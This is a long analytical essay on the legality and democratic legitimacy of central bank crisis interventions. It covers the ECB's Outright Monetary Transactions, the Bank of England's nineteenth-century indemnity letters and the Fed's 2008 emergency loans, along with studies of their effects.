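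A central bank can end the run with a promise, because it can buy bonds without limit. Suppose it promises to buy the example state's bonds whenever their yield, the annual return at the current price, rises above 4 per cent. Investors who believe the promise no longer have to fear that others will push the rate to 7 per cent. The state can pay its debts at 4 per cent, so they are willing to lend at slightly less. Nobody then wants to sell to the central bank, because bonds fetch a higher price in the market. The run ends without the central bank buying any bonds.

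*The “Mystery of the Printing Press”* (Corsetti and Dedola, 2012) uses a mathematical model to work out when a central bank's purchases of government debt can prevent a default. A central bank that buys this debt replaces an asset that may default with its own money, which can lose value only through inflation. Investors accept a lower return on that money, so the exchange reduces the state's total borrowing cost. If the central bank buys more than a critical amount, a government that is not in deep trouble will prefer raising taxes or cutting spending to defaulting, so the central bank does not have to be ready to finance everything the state needs.

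The model also shows when the promise fails. If the economy is very weak, the state may default anyway and the central bank takes a loss. Unless governments cover that loss or are themselves strongly averse to inflation, the bank may cause more inflation than it wants. In the example, a state that could manage a surplus of only 3 per cent of GDP could not pay even at 3 per cent interest, so buying its bonds would be a subsidy. With governments, as with banks, officials therefore have the difficult task of telling illiquidity from insolvency in the middle of a panic.

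### "Within our mandate"

In 2012 investors also worried about redenomination risk, the risk that a country would leave the euro and repay its debts in a weaker new currency. Suppose an investor lends Italy €1,000 for two years and sees a 10 per cent chance that it will repay her in new lira worth 30 per cent less. Her expected loss is €30, so she wants about 1.5 percentage points of extra interest a year, even if she is certain that Italy will pay every lira it owes. This fear can make an exit more likely, because higher interest rates make it harder for the country to stay in the euro.

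Asmussen (2013), in *Introductory statement by the ECB*, told Germany's constitutional court that yields on two-year bonds peaked in July 2012 at 6.6 per cent for Spain and 5.1 per cent for Italy, while the ECB's main rate was 0.75 per cent. In the ECB's models, economic fundamentals could not explain up to 2 percentage points of the gap between these countries' yields and Germany's. That is a large premium, but it is less than half the difference between either country's yield and the ECB's rate. Even by the ECB's own estimate, most of that difference reflected other things, including real doubts about Spain's and Italy's finances.

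Draghi made his pledge to an investment conference in London on 26 July 2012 (Draghi, 2012, *Verbatim of the remarks made by Mario Draghi*). "Within our mandate," he said, "the ECB is ready to do whatever it takes to preserve the euro." He then gave the legal justification. Governments were paying premiums for the risk of default, for the difficulty of selling their bonds and, increasingly, for "convertibility", his word for redenomination. He said these premiums fell within the ECB's mandate to the extent that they did not come from the borrower's own condition, and to the extent that their size blocked the transmission of monetary policy.

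Transmission is how a change in the ECB's interest rate reaches the rest of the economy. It depends on banks, whose borrowing costs depend on their government's. Banks use government bonds as collateral, and when a state loses its credit rating, its banks usually lose theirs too. If fear of a break-up pushes up Spanish yields, a sound Spanish company may pay more for a loan even after the ECB has cut its rate. The ECB then cannot steer prices across the whole euro area, so on Draghi's argument, reducing the premium that this fear adds to yields is monetary policy, even if it also helps the Spanish government. The disruption was visible in Spain, where, Asmussen reported, banks had to repay €36 billion of bonds between April and July 2012 and could sell no more than €0.5 billion of new ones.

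The argument covers only premiums that the borrower has not earned. But it makes a purchase's legality depend on its purpose, and a central bank can give a monetary purpose for almost anything it buys. The Bundesbank objected that if any measure with a plausible link to price stability were lawful, the treaty's limits would be superfluous. It added that a central bank's independence is legitimate only because the bank keeps to a clearly defined framework, especially in a crisis.

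Draghi had no programme to announce in London. On 2 August he said only that the ECB "may undertake" purchases large enough to reach its objective and would design them in the coming weeks, Business Recorder reported. Quinn finds it legally troubling that the turning point of the euro crisis was a speech and a press release instead of a legal enactment.

### The terms of the programme

The press release came on 6 September. The ECB's *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012) set these terms for Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT):

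- The ECB would buy government bonds on the secondary market, concentrating on those due within one to three years.
- It set no limit in advance on the amount.
- It would buy only the bonds of states in a programme with the ESM or its predecessor, which meant accepting strict conditions on their economic policies. A precautionary credit line could qualify.
- If a state defaulted, the ECB would rank equally with other bondholders.
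- It would take as much money out of the banking system as the purchases put in.
- It would publish its total holdings every week and a breakdown by country every month.

The ECB's Governing Council, which includes the heads of the national central banks, kept full discretion over when to start and stop buying bonds, so a state that met the conditions was not entitled to purchases.

Several of the terms corrected flaws in an earlier scheme, the Securities Markets Programme, under which the ECB had accumulated just under €210 billion of bonds since May 2010. That scheme was limited in size, and the ECB kept its claim to be repaid before other creditors. Such a claim can defeat the purpose of buying the bonds. If the ECB holds half of a state's bonds and is repaid first, the other investors bear the whole loss in a default, so each purchase gives them more reason to sell.

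The ECB used the bonds' short maturities in two arguments. At the press conference that day, Draghi explained that bonds of up to three years were close to the short-term rates the ECB normally controls (Draghi and Constâncio, *Introductory statement to the press conference (with Q&A)*, 2012). In court, Asmussen argued that the programme was "effectively limited", because only so many bonds fall due within three years. To investors, the ECB had instead emphasised that it set no cap on purchases. The two descriptions are compatible, because the pool of bonds it could buy was finite even without a cap.

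Draghi defended the conditions by saying the programme needed "two legs". Investors' expectations had pushed countries into a "bad equilibrium", the 7 per cent row of the table, which justified the central bank's intervention. But the countries' own policy mistakes had made them vulnerable, so their governments had to act as well. Without conditions, he argued, the ECB's purchases would not work and it would lose its independence.

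Yields fell after the announcement, and the ECB never bought a bond under OMT. As a result, nobody found out whether the bank would have bought without limit, or whether it would have stopped when a state broke its promises.

### Weidmann's vote against

One member of the Governing Council voted against the decision. Draghi did not tell reporters who it was, but Jens Weidmann, the president of the Bundesbank, soon explained his vote in a newspaper interview. Weidmann (2012), in *There is no point in trying to dress up the facts*, objected above all that the programme would spread financial risk among the taxpayers of different countries, and that only parliaments may do this.

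The national central banks were to share the risk in proportion to their stakes in the ECB. Suppose they bought €100 billion of one state's bonds and lost half. A country whose central bank held a quarter of the shares would bear €12.5 billion of the loss, though its parliament had never voted on the purchase. The Fed and the Bank of England also buy government bonds, but the Bundesbank pointed out that each buys its own government's debt, so a loss does not move money from one country's taxpayers to another's.

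Asmussen replied that the central banks of the euro area had set aside €56.5 billion in provisions and €76.6 billion in reserves by the end of 2012. They could also carry a loss forward and cover it from later profits, so governments would not have to pay immediately. His reply is reassuring about how much governments might have to pay and when, but it does not address Weidmann's objection, which was about who had the right to take the risk.

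The two sides also disagreed about whether anyone could identify the panic. The Bundesbank argued that no method reliably separates the part of a yield that reflects fear from the part that reflects weak finances. It said economists can confirm a fault in the transmission of monetary policy only years later, when they have the data, so any estimate made during the crisis would be arbitrary. The ECB answered that yields had shot up in the first half of 2012 with no matching decline in the countries' fundamentals. That is good evidence that something besides fundamentals raised yields, but it doesn't show by how much. The disagreement was really over how much evidence the ECB needed before buying bonds. The Bundesbank wanted especially strong evidence because purchases might endanger price stability, while the ECB thought the risks of not acting were greater.

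The wording of the ban on financing governments favoured Draghi. But if a bank buys a new bond from the Spanish treasury on Monday, knowing that the ECB will buy it at the same price on Tuesday, the bank risks almost nothing and the ECB has in effect lent to Spain. Posner made the same kind of objection to the Fed's shell companies. Asmussen accepted that the ban covers such indirect lending. He said that the ECB would not buy newly issued bonds at certain times, and that it would watch for collusion and react if a state shifted all its borrowing to short maturities. How well these measures prevented indirect lending would depend on how long investors had to hold a bond and how sure they were that the ECB would buy it.

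The Bundesbank's most concrete evidence was about the conditions. In August 2012 Greece was far behind on its rescue programme and the other governments were withholding its rescue loans, so it sold short-term debt, mostly to Greek banks. The banks could afford it because the euro area's central banks had just agreed to accept much more of that debt as security for emergency loans. Central banks had kept Greece funded after elected governments had stopped paying. OMT had stricter rules, but the Bundesbank saw a dilemma in them. If a state failed to meet its conditions, the ECB would have to stop buying its bonds just when the panic and the damage to transmission were likely to be worst.

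Weidmann doubted that the programme was needed. Many euro countries had coped with yields of 7 per cent or more in the past, and he thought they could do so again for a while. Gradual refinancing partly supports his view, because it gives the state in the example about two years. But this holds only if investors keep lending at 7 per cent, and Spain's banks had already found that they could hardly borrow.

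He later granted that OMT had "calmed investors' fear of losing money" but still opposed it, according to Central Banking's *Weidmann says sovereign bond purchases are ‘sweet poison’ for governments*. These positions are consistent, because a good result does not rebut an objection about who may decide.

### What elected governments kept and lost

Governments had to act before the ECB could buy bonds. Asked when purchases for Spain might begin, Draghi said this was now up to the Spanish government and the other euro area governments. Spain would have to apply for a programme, the others would have to agree, and they would settle the detailed conditions with the European Commission and, if it was willing, the International Monetary Fund. According to the think tank Bruegel, Asmussen agreed at the court hearing that national parliaments would have to consent before the ECB could activate OMT.

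This partly answers Weidmann's objection, but the parliaments would have had less control than that implies. They would have voted on a programme from a fund of fixed size, and their approval would also have allowed the ECB to buy as many bonds as it chose.

The conditions could also limit what voters in a troubled country were able to decide. Fontan (2015), in *The ECB*, describes how the bank used its earlier programme in Italy. In August 2011 its leaders wrote to the prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, listing the reforms they wanted in return for buying Italian bonds. The reforms included changes to public services and labour law, far from monetary policy, and the bank's leaders wanted the government to act by decree instead of through the usual parliamentary process. When Berlusconi resisted some of the measures that autumn, the ECB held back on purchases while Italian yields reached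 record levels, and it resumed buying after he announced his resignation. Fontan counts this restraint as one cause of Berlusconi's fall. OMT was more open, since its conditions would come from a formal programme and not a private letter. But a government that had lost investors' confidence would have had about as much freedom to refuse the conditions as AIG had in 2008.

The pledge also raised the question of who decides which countries belong to the euro. At the September press conference a reporter asked Draghi what democratic authority he had to call the currency irreversible, since the treaty gives the ECB no such role. He repeated that countering unfounded fears of a break-up fell within the mandate, which did not answer the question. Weidmann insisted that only elected bodies can decide membership, and the Bundesbank noted that a country's voters might one day choose to leave. OMT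 could not have stopped them, but it could make a panic less likely to force a country out against its voters' wishes, and in that respect it protected an elected government's choice. Draghi promised more than that by calling the euro irreversible. According to the Bundesbank, a central bank could guarantee every country's membership only by financing each government without conditions or limits, which the treaty forbids.

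Governments also lost some of the pressure to solve the problem themselves. Supporters of bond purchases often argued that the ECB had to act because no government could act in time. The Bundesbank feared that this argument would become self-fulfilling. Rescuing another country and cutting one's own budget are both unpopular, and a government that expects the central bank to step in can avoid doing either. That leaves the central bank as the only institution able to act in time.

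## How elected governments cover or ratify a breach of the law

Elected politicians can give officials authority they lack by writing an emergency power into law before a crisis, backing the officials while they act, or approving the action afterwards. Britain did all three for the Bank of England. In the panics of 1847, 1857 and 1866, ministers openly invited the Bank to break an Act of Parliament and promised to ask Parliament to forgive the breach.

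### Three letters to the Bank of England

The Bank Charter Act of 1844 let the Bank issue £14 million of notes backed by securities. It had to back every further pound with gold. The Act also split the Bank into an Issue Department, which held the gold and issued the notes, and a Banking Department, which took deposits and lent from its own reserve of notes. Huang and Thomas, in *The ghost of crises past, present and future*, explain the flaw in this design. In a panic everyone wanted the Bank's notes, so the Banking Department could run out of them while the Issue Department still had plenty of gold.

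The Bank of England came close to running out of cash in November 1857. On the 11th its Banking Department held £957,000 in notes and £504,000 in coin, against private deposits of £12.9 million. The next day the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Sir George Cornewall Lewis, wrote to the Bank. They said that if the directors found it necessary to exceed the legal limit on issuing notes, the government would propose a bill of indemnity, a law that frees people from liability for an illegal act. In return the Bank was not to lower its interest rate, then 10 per cent. Ministers had sent a similar letter in 1847. In 1866 the Chancellor, William Gladstone, told the Commons that his own letter was substantially the same as the first two, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

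The Bank exceeded the limit only in 1857. People hoard notes because they fear the supply will run out, so a letter could end a panic without the Bank printing extra notes. For the same reason, the ECB never had to buy a bond under OMT. In 1847 the letter also came after the worst had passed. The Bank's lending in London stayed level for about ten days and then fell.

In 1857 the crisis was still deepening. Two large Scottish banks and a London bill broker had failed within days of one another. Lewis told the Commons, according to Hansard, that the Bank's London lending rose from £7.3 million on 9 November to £12.0 million on the 27th. The Bank moved £2 million of extra notes to the Banking Department in two steps, on 12 and 13 November, and most of them stayed there. The public held at most £928,000 of the extra notes, on 20 November, and none by 1 December.

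In 1866 ministers moved faster, announcing their letter the day after the discount house Overend, Gurney & Company collapsed. The Bank's reserve had almost halved in a day but was still a little over £3 million, about twice its level in 1857. *The politics of last resort lending and the Overend & Gurney crisis* (Schneider 2021) points to another reason for restraint, that any profit on the extra notes was formally due to the Treasury. The government set the same condition in all three crises, so it cannot by itself explain why 1857 was different. It may also have been a weak deterrent, since Huang and Thomas find no evidence that the Bank ever handed over its crisis profits.

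### What Parliament was asked to forgive

The Bank had broken no law in 1847, so it needed no indemnity. The House of Commons nevertheless resolved in February 1848, without calling a vote, that ministers had been justified in recommending a course "at variance with" the Act.

In 1857 the government recalled Parliament early. Lewis told the Commons that ministers had acted on their own judgement, without pressure from the Bank's directors. He listed, day by day, how far the Bank had gone over the limit. He said the House should refuse the indemnity if it thought the government had been wrong. The bill confirmed the notes already issued. Because the crisis was not over, it also let the Bank exceed the limit until 28 days after Parliament reassembled in the new year, provided the Bank kept its rate at 10 per cent.

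Several members supported the bill but disliked how the government had presented it. Hansard reports Sir Henry Willoughby complaining that the House was relying on the Chancellor's speech and some letters, although the Chancellor was "one of the parties who required indemnity". He wanted a committee to establish the facts first. Gladstone, then out of office, objected that the Bank did not answer to Parliament, so the House was forgiving acts it knew nothing about. He proposed that the bill cover only acts certified by the Treasury, which did answer to Parliament.

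In the final debate, recorded in Hansard's *Bank Issues Indemnity Bill*, the Irish member John Vance made a sharper complaint. He said the Bank liked the existing law because it could blame the government for authorizing the breach if things went wrong. He wanted the directors to decide for themselves and bear the responsibility. He also thought the delay before the letter was unfair, because firms that failed just before it came might have been as sound as those that survived a day longer.

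Parliament was not really free to refuse. The notes were already in circulation, the panic might return, and a refusal would have exposed the directors to punishment for doing what ministers had recommended. But the House knew which law the Bank had broken, by how much, and who had told it to. The central banks of 2008 and 2012 did not have to meet this demanding standard of openness because they denied breaking any law.

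The arrangement was also partly planned. William Cotton, governor of the Bank when Parliament passed the 1844 Act, later testified that he had raised the danger of a panic with its author, Sir Robert Peel. Peel replied, "I dare say men will be found willing" to assume a grave responsibility if necessary. He chose to keep the limit strict on paper and rely on ministers to break it in a panic. This protected the rule from casual exceptions, but each letter made the next one easier. Lewis relied on the precedent of 1847, and by 1866 Gladstone could cite two.

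### Breaking the law and submitting to judgment

Peel's view has an older philosophical basis. John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) defines prerogative as the executive's power to act for the public good "without the prescription of the law, and sometimes even against it". Locke justifies this power on the grounds that legislatures are often not sitting, move slowly when they are, and cannot foresee every case in which strictly applying a law will do harm. His example is pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading.

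Locke thinks the people permit this power by going along with it. If they question a particular use, they judge it by whether it tended to their good or harm. The main objection is that he gives them no way to deliver a verdict. When the executive and the people disagree, he accepts that there is "no judge on earth", which leaves only an appeal to heaven, by which he means revolution. Revolution is not a practical remedy for a doubtful loan to an investment bank. Locke also reports that the reigns of good princes were said to be the most dangerous to liberty, because worse successors treated their acts as precedents.

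In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the legal scholar Oren Gross argues that when officials stretch the law to fit an emergency, the stretched reading stays in the law after the emergency ends. He would rather they broke the law openly. In his extra-legal measures model, an official who believes that only an illegal act can avert a disaster may commit it, but must disclose what she did and accept the consequences. The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to punish her or ratify the act. She remains liable if the public never decides.

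Gross illustrates this with George Little, a US Navy captain who seized a Danish ship during hostilities with France. The president had ordered the navy to seize ships sailing to or from French ports, but Congress had authorized the seizure only of ships sailing to them. The Danish ship was sailing from a French port. In 1804 the Supreme Court held that the president's order did not excuse Little and that he owed damages. Congress later reimbursed him, though the seizure remained illegal.

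Gross writes about war and terrorism and explicitly leaves out economic crises, so applying his model to central banks extends it. The indemnity of 1857 still fits the model well, because the ministers admitted the breach and Parliament could have refused to forgive it. The fit is imperfect because the ministers had promised the indemnity in advance, which removed much of the risk that Gross wants officials to feel.

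Critics say the model gives officials permission to break the law. Gross answers that officials will hesitate if they cannot be sure of ratification. But he concedes that when Americans sue federal officials for violating their constitutional rights, the government now pays the officials' costs almost automatically, and an official who expects that has less to fear. A greater weakness is that the model depends on officials admitting they broke the law. An official who can find any plausible legal argument has every reason to use it instead, as Gross notes of American presidents since Lincoln. Even Thomas Jefferson, whose ideas Gross builds on, admitted only in a private letter that the Louisiana Purchase went beyond the Constitution.

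Central bankers have another reason not to admit to breaking the law. If Draghi had said in July 2012 that the treaty forbade bond purchases but he would make them anyway, investors would have expected a court to stop him and found his promise much less credible.

### Writing the emergency into law

In June 1873 the Chancellor, Robert Lowe, tried to replace the letters with a statute. According to Hansard, his bill would authorize a temporary increase in the note issue "in certain contingencies". The Spectator reported that the prime minister, the Chancellor, and the governor and deputy governor of the Bank could together suspend the limit if they agreed that there was a panic, the exchange rate favoured Britain and the interest rate had reached 12 per cent. The magazine accepted that the bill would legalize a necessary step, but objected to giving the Bank's two officers a vote on suspending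 an Act, since they answered to nobody. It added that a panic could also ruin English commerce when the interest rate was only 10 per cent.

The second objection was sound, because the Bank's rate was only 10 per cent in November 1857, the one time it needed the extra notes. Lowe's bill would not have helped unless the Bank had raised the rate again. A precise condition written in calm times can exclude the crisis that comes. The bill failed, and when war broke out in 1914 ministers again used a letter. UK Parliament's *Currency and Bank Notes Act 1914* (1914) indemnified the Bank within days and let the Treasury authorize further issues.

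Parliament created a permanent procedure for raising the limit 84 years after Peel's Act. Under UK Parliament's *Currency and Bank Notes Act 1928* (1928), the Treasury could raise it above £260 million if the Bank asked, for up to six months at a time. The Treasury had to lay the decision before both Houses immediately, and it could not keep an increase going for more than two years unless Parliament agreed. The Act set out who decided, for how long, and who had to be told, but it did not define a panic. As The Gazette's *Treasury Minute dated the 21st August, 1931* (1931) shows, the Treasury used this power during a run on the pound in August 1931 to keep the limit at £275 million for another three weeks, so nobody had to break the law.

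In *Unelected Power*, Paul Tucker (2018) argues that a democracy may give power to an independent agency, whose officials voters cannot remove, when three conditions hold. The public broadly agrees on the purpose, politicians have trouble keeping their own promises about it (as with inflation), and the task does not involve big choices about who gains and who loses. The legislature should then set a goal that it can monitor. The agency should decide by committee vote, publish the principles it will follow, and interfere with people's freedoms no more than the goal requires.

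Emergency lending fits these conditions badly, and Tucker adds a separate rule for emergencies. Cornish (2018) reports in *A banker's quest for legitimacy*, a review of Tucker's book, that Tucker wants governments and legislatures to state in advance, "preferably in law", how an agency's powers would be extended, if at all. Elected politicians could, for example, extend the powers formally and temporarily. If the agency already has the legal power but would be using it in a way that neither the public nor legislators had remotely contemplated, Tucker says it should consult elected politicians first. He thinks the ECB should have done so.

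The main objection is that Tucker relies on legislators to do work they have little reason to do. A reviewer in The American Interest calls this "a big if" and observes that after the 2008 crisis elected politicians seemed more interested in revenge than in oversight. R Street's *Steering Central Banking Past Scylla and Charybdis (the Technocrats and the Politicians)* doubts that Congress, as now organized, can oversee the Fed properly. Legislators also face Locke's problem of foresight. Congress had written section 13(3) in advance, and the Fed still had to stretch it. The 1928 Act avoided much of this problem because it dealt with a single number, but it is much harder to say in advance which firms a central bank may save.

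### The backing that the Fed and the ECB received

The law has required the Treasury to approve the Fed's emergency loans only since 2010, but in 2008 the Fed wanted the Treasury's support anyway. Like the British letters, Paulson's letter about Bear Stearns put a minister's name to a risky decision by the central bank. But he did not invite the Fed to break a law, and he did not promise to ask Congress to approve the loan.

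On 16 September 2008 Paulson and Bernanke told congressional leaders about the loan to AIG. By Bernanke's account, Senate Majority Leader Harry Reid replied that Congress had not formally approved the loan and that the decision was Paulson and Bernanke's. The next day Bernanke told Paulson that the Fed could not keep doing this alone and that they had to go to Congress. They met its leaders on the 18th, and the Treasury soon asked for $700 billion to buy troubled assets.

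The House of Representatives rejected the bill on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, and share prices fell steeply the same day. The Senate passed an amended version on 1 October by 74 to 25, and the House accepted it two days later by 263 to 171. The process took about two weeks and ended a month before an election.

These votes are the most explicit authorization in either modern case. Congress showed in the first vote that it could refuse, so its later consent means more. That consent was hardly free, since members had just seen markets fall after the refusal, but legislators often vote under pressure from events. The more important limit is that the law gave the Treasury money for future spending but did not declare the loans to Bear Stearns and AIG lawful or indemnify anyone for them. A member could vote for it while believing that the Fed had exceeded its powers. Congress did require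 the Fed to disclose much more about its crisis lending, but that did not amount to approving the loans.

The ECB got its backing faster and in vaguer terms. On 27 July 2012, the day after Draghi's speech in London, German chancellor Angela Merkel and French president François Hollande jointly declared that they were determined to do everything to protect the euro area. They added that member states and European institutions must each meet their obligations within their own areas of responsibility. The statement helped Draghi, because investors had reason to fear that Germany would resist him. But he had not yet announced a programme, so the two leaders could not have approved its terms, and they did not say where the ECB's responsibilities ended.

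### Whether tacit support is enough

Locke would probably count this kind of support as consent, since he held that the people authorize prerogative by acquiescing in it. That view has some merit, because the governments best placed to object to Draghi's pledge knew about it and chose to help. If they had thought the ECB was usurping their powers, they could have said so, and a public objection from Berlin might have been enough to make the pledge fail.

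But politicians have other reasons to keep quiet. A government that neither approves nor objects can share the credit if the rescue works and blame the central bank if it fails. Reid's reply left Congress in that position. Palmerston and Lewis gave up that option when they signed their letter, because they could no longer say the Bank had acted alone. Political support is better evidence of consent when politicians risk something by giving it.

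The supporters must also have the power to grant the missing legal authority. A Treasury secretary cannot waive a limit that Congress enacted, and two leaders cannot amend the EU treaty. The British ministers could not waive the 1844 Act either, which is why they promised to go to Parliament. If the Fed and the ECB acted within the law, as they maintained, they needed no waiver, and the backing of elected governments made a lawful but contestable choice easier to defend. If they acted outside it, tacit support could protect them politically but could not give them the legal authority they lacked.

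## What the interventions achieved and whether the public credited them

Defenders of the Fed and the ECB mainly cite results, some of which are much easier to measure than others. Bond prices moved within hours of Draghi's speech, but the effects on jobs and output took years to appear, and by then many other things had changed.

### How far OMT lowered yields

An event study compares prices just before and after an announcement. If the interval is short, little else can have happened, so the announcement probably caused any price change. For OMT, the dates are Draghi's speech on 26 July 2012 and the ECB's announcements on 2 August and 6 September.

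Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza (2016), in *The financial and macroeconomic effects of the OMT announcements*, found that the announcements lowered Italian and Spanish two-year yields by about 2 percentage points. German and French yields of the same maturity did not change. This helps rule out other explanations, such as an expected cut in the ECB's interest rate, which would have lowered yields in all four countries.

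A fall of 2 percentage points would save the example state, with debt of 120 per cent of GDP, 0.4 per cent of GDP in the first year and 2.4 per cent a year once it had refinanced all its debt at the lower rate. Spain and Italy saved proportionally less because yields on longer bonds fell less.

Altavilla and colleagues then put the fall in yields into a model of how finance and the wider economy interact in the four countries. In the model, output, credit and prices rose significantly in Italy and Spain, while the effects in France and Germany were small. These results are less secure than the event study because the model assumes that banks passed on cheaper funding in the usual way, and many Italian and Spanish banks were too weak to do so.

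### Which fears the ECB reduced

Draghi's legal argument depended on how much of a country's bond yield came from fear of a euro break-up or the difficulty of selling the bonds, and how much the government's own finances justified. In *ECB Policies Involving Government Bond Purchases*, Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Vissing-Jorgensen (2018) tried to measure these parts separately for Italy, Spain and Portugal.

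The method relies on different bonds carrying different risks. Spain had issued some bonds in dollars under foreign law, and its parliament could not convert those into a new Spanish currency, so their extra yield reflects only the fear of default. If Spain left the euro, a safe Spanish company's euro debt under Spanish law would be converted, so its extra yield, after subtracting the company's own default risk, reflects the fear of a euro exit. The rest of the government's premium is due to market segmentation, in which the usual buyers have dropped out and the remaining ones want a discount.

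If a Spanish government bond paid 4 percentage points more than a safe one, for example, the dollar bonds might account for 1.7 points and the company's debt for 0.6. That would leave 1.7 points for segmentation. The table shows how much each part contributed to the fall in yields after the announcements of OMT and of the earlier Securities Markets Programme, taken together:

| | Less fear of default | Less fear of leaving the euro | Less segmentation |
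|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Spain | 42% | 15% | 43% |
| Portugal | 40% | 24% | 36% |
| Average | 37% | 13% | 50% |

In December 2012 Draghi said the main aim of OMT was to remove break-up risk. By this estimate, lower break-up risk accounted for the smallest part of the fall in yields, and for none of it in Italy. That somewhat weakens the justification he stressed most. But about half of the fall in Italian and Spanish yields came from the earlier programme, which the ECB had justified as a response to malfunctioning markets, so break-up risk may have mattered more for OMT alone. Fears of break-up and default also reinforce each other, since a country that might leave the euro is more likely to default.

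The 37 per cent is more awkward for the ECB, because the estimate cannot show why investors worried less about default. They may have done so because the panic had ended or because governments would have to accept conditions. They may also have concluded that taxpayers in stronger countries would pay if necessary, which was what Weidmann objected to.

Share prices across the EU rose by about 13 per cent in response to OMT, and companies outside finance gained too. Krishnamurthy and colleagues estimated that the two programmes together brought benefits of around €1,000 billion and cost taxpayers in the stronger countries no more than €275 billion. They left out wages and unlisted companies, so the benefits may have been greater. A ratio of nearly four to one is a good reason to think the policy was worthwhile overall, but the measured gains went to shareholders and bondholders while taxpayers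 carried the risk.

### Why repayment proves less than it seems to

The Fed's emergency loans under section 13(3) peaked at $710 billion. The Congressional Research Service reports that borrowers repaid the loans in full with interest and that the Fed made more than $30 billion, over half of it from AIG. The Treasury made another $17.6 billion by selling its AIG shares. Many people wrongly believe that the Fed lost money on the rescues.

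The $30 billion is the difference between what the Fed received and what it paid out. It does not account for administrative costs or the interest the Fed could have earned by holding Treasury bonds instead. By one estimate, the market-wide facilities had income of $8.1 billion and a cost of funds of $1.1 billion, leaving a profit of $7 billion.

A lender can also get all its money back on a loan that it should have priced higher or never made. Suppose the Fed lends $100 billion for a year at 3.5 per cent, the rate it charged on the first Bear Stearns loan. The borrower has a one-in-ten chance of failing, in which case the Fed recovers $50 billion. On average the Fed gets back $98.15 billion, a loss of $1.85 billion, but nine times out of ten it will report a profit of $3.5 billion. To break even on average it would have to charge about 5.6 per cent. A private lender would want still more,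 because the losses would come when it could least afford them.

According to the Congressional Research Service, some of the Fed's emergency loans exposed taxpayers to more risk than ordinary lending to banks did, because the Fed gave up safeguards such as the right to pursue the borrower for any shortfall.

As evidence, hundreds of repayments are closer to one successful bet than to hundreds, because the loans all depended on the same recovery. The Fed, the Treasury and Congress were also supporting the economy in many other ways, which raised the value of the collateral. AIG's later return to profit, for instance, does not settle whether it was solvent in September 2008.

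Repayment gives some support to the Fed lawyers' claim that the Fed could reasonably expect its money back, but it is weak evidence on whether the loans were wise. Preventing a depression would have been worth a loss, and lending to a firm that could have failed harmlessly would have been a mistake even if the loan made a profit.

### How much worse the recession might have been

The strongest claim for the Fed is that it prevented a much deeper recession. Del Negro, Eggertsson and colleagues (2017), in *The Great Escape?*, tested this with a mathematical model. Companies in the model pay for investment partly by selling private assets, such as other firms' debt, but they can sell only a fraction of these at a time. In the crisis that fraction suddenly shrinks, so companies raise less money and investment falls. Consumption falls as well, because the central bank cannot cut its interest rate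 below zero. The Fed helps by swapping money and government debt, which people can always spend or sell, for the private assets that are hard to sell.

In the main scenario, the fall in output would have been 30 per cent larger without the Fed's intervention, and the fall in inflation 40 per cent larger. A 5 per cent fall in output, for example, would have become 6.5 per cent. If people had expected the freeze to last longer, doing nothing could have led to a second Great Depression.

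The result therefore depends heavily on how long people expected the crisis to last, which is hard to establish. It also covers the Fed's lending to ordinary banks, which did not need section 13(3). Del Negro worked at the New York Fed, which made many of the loans, but the paper states its limits openly. It leaves out the costs of intervening and any effect on how much risk firms take later, and it does not judge whether the policy was right.

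The economists Alan Blinder and Mark Zandi looked at the whole US response in the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *The Financial Crisis* (2015). They used a large statistical model of the US economy to simulate the recession with and without various policies. Without any of them, they estimate, output would have fallen by close to 14 per cent instead of about 4, and more than 17 million jobs would have disappeared, about twice the actual number. The table gives their estimates for 2011:

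| Policies | Extra GDP | Extra jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Tax cuts and public spending | 3.3% | 2.7 million |
| Financial measures | 5.6% | 4.9 million |
| Everything together | 16.3% | 10.1 million |

The figure of 4.9 million jobs is the best available for the financial rescue as a whole, but it does not isolate the effect of the emergency loans. It also covers the Fed's large bond purchases, the Treasury's capital for banks, guarantees of bank debt, and the tests that showed which banks could survive a worse recession.

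One also cannot simply divide the credit among the policies. The two groups of measures add a total of 8.9 per cent to GDP when Blinder and Zandi simulate them separately, but 16.3 per cent when they simulate them together. Most of the 7.4-point difference comes from policies strengthening one another. For example, a tax credit for home buyers does more good when banks are sound, because the buyers can get a mortgage.

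The no-response scenario assumes that officials would have taken no extraordinary measures, which Blinder and Zandi themselves find hard to imagine. Truthout focused its criticism of their earlier study, from 2010, on the same assumption, asking what the Fed and the Treasury would have done without the bailouts. Officials could have taken over failing firms or rescued them on harsher terms. The comparison shows that the rescue was better than nothing, but not whether it was better than the different rescue that most of its critics wanted.

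### Risk-taking, weak firms and unequal gains

The most common objection to rescues is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the losses, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Whatever It Takes* (Acharya, Eisert and colleagues, 2019) reviews studies of the US banks that received capital from the Treasury after the 2008 vote in Congress. Two found that these banks made riskier loans afterwards, one found no change, and another found that large banks took more risk and small banks less. A study of German bailouts between 1999 and 2009 found that rescued banks became more cautious.

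These studies examine gifts or sales of capital, and a short-term loan from a central bank may affect a firm differently. They also compare rescued banks with others. If a rescue leads every large bank to expect help in the next crisis, all of them may take more risk, and this comparison will miss the shared increase.

Acharya and colleagues' own research examines a different harm. Spanish and Italian banks held many of their governments' bonds, so they gained when OMT raised the bonds' prices, even though the ECB gave them nothing. Some were still short of capital and did not want to admit losses on old loans, so they engaged in what economists call zombie lending. They lent more to struggling customers, at lower interest rates than the most creditworthy companies paid, so that those customers could keep up their payments.

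About 8 per cent of the loans in the sample after OMT were of this kind. They delayed failures more than they prevented them. By 2016 around 15 per cent of the zombie firms had defaulted, compared with 7.5 per cent of the others. In industries with a typical increase in zombie firms, healthy firms invested less than they otherwise would have, by an amount equal to 12.5 per cent of their capital, and their employment growth was 5.5 percentage points lower.

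Acharya and colleagues found no rise in investment or employment at firms whose banks had gained from OMT. This seems to conflict with the model of Altavilla and colleagues, which predicted higher output in Italy and Spain. Both can be right, because the study by Acharya and colleagues compared firms whose banks gained a lot with firms whose banks gained little. That comparison could not detect a benefit that reached every firm, such as the survival of the euro. Acharya and colleagues think OMT probably did prevent a worse downturn or even a break-up, but they criticize governments for not also forcing weak banks to raise capital or close. Banks with enough capital lent more to healthy firms after OMT.

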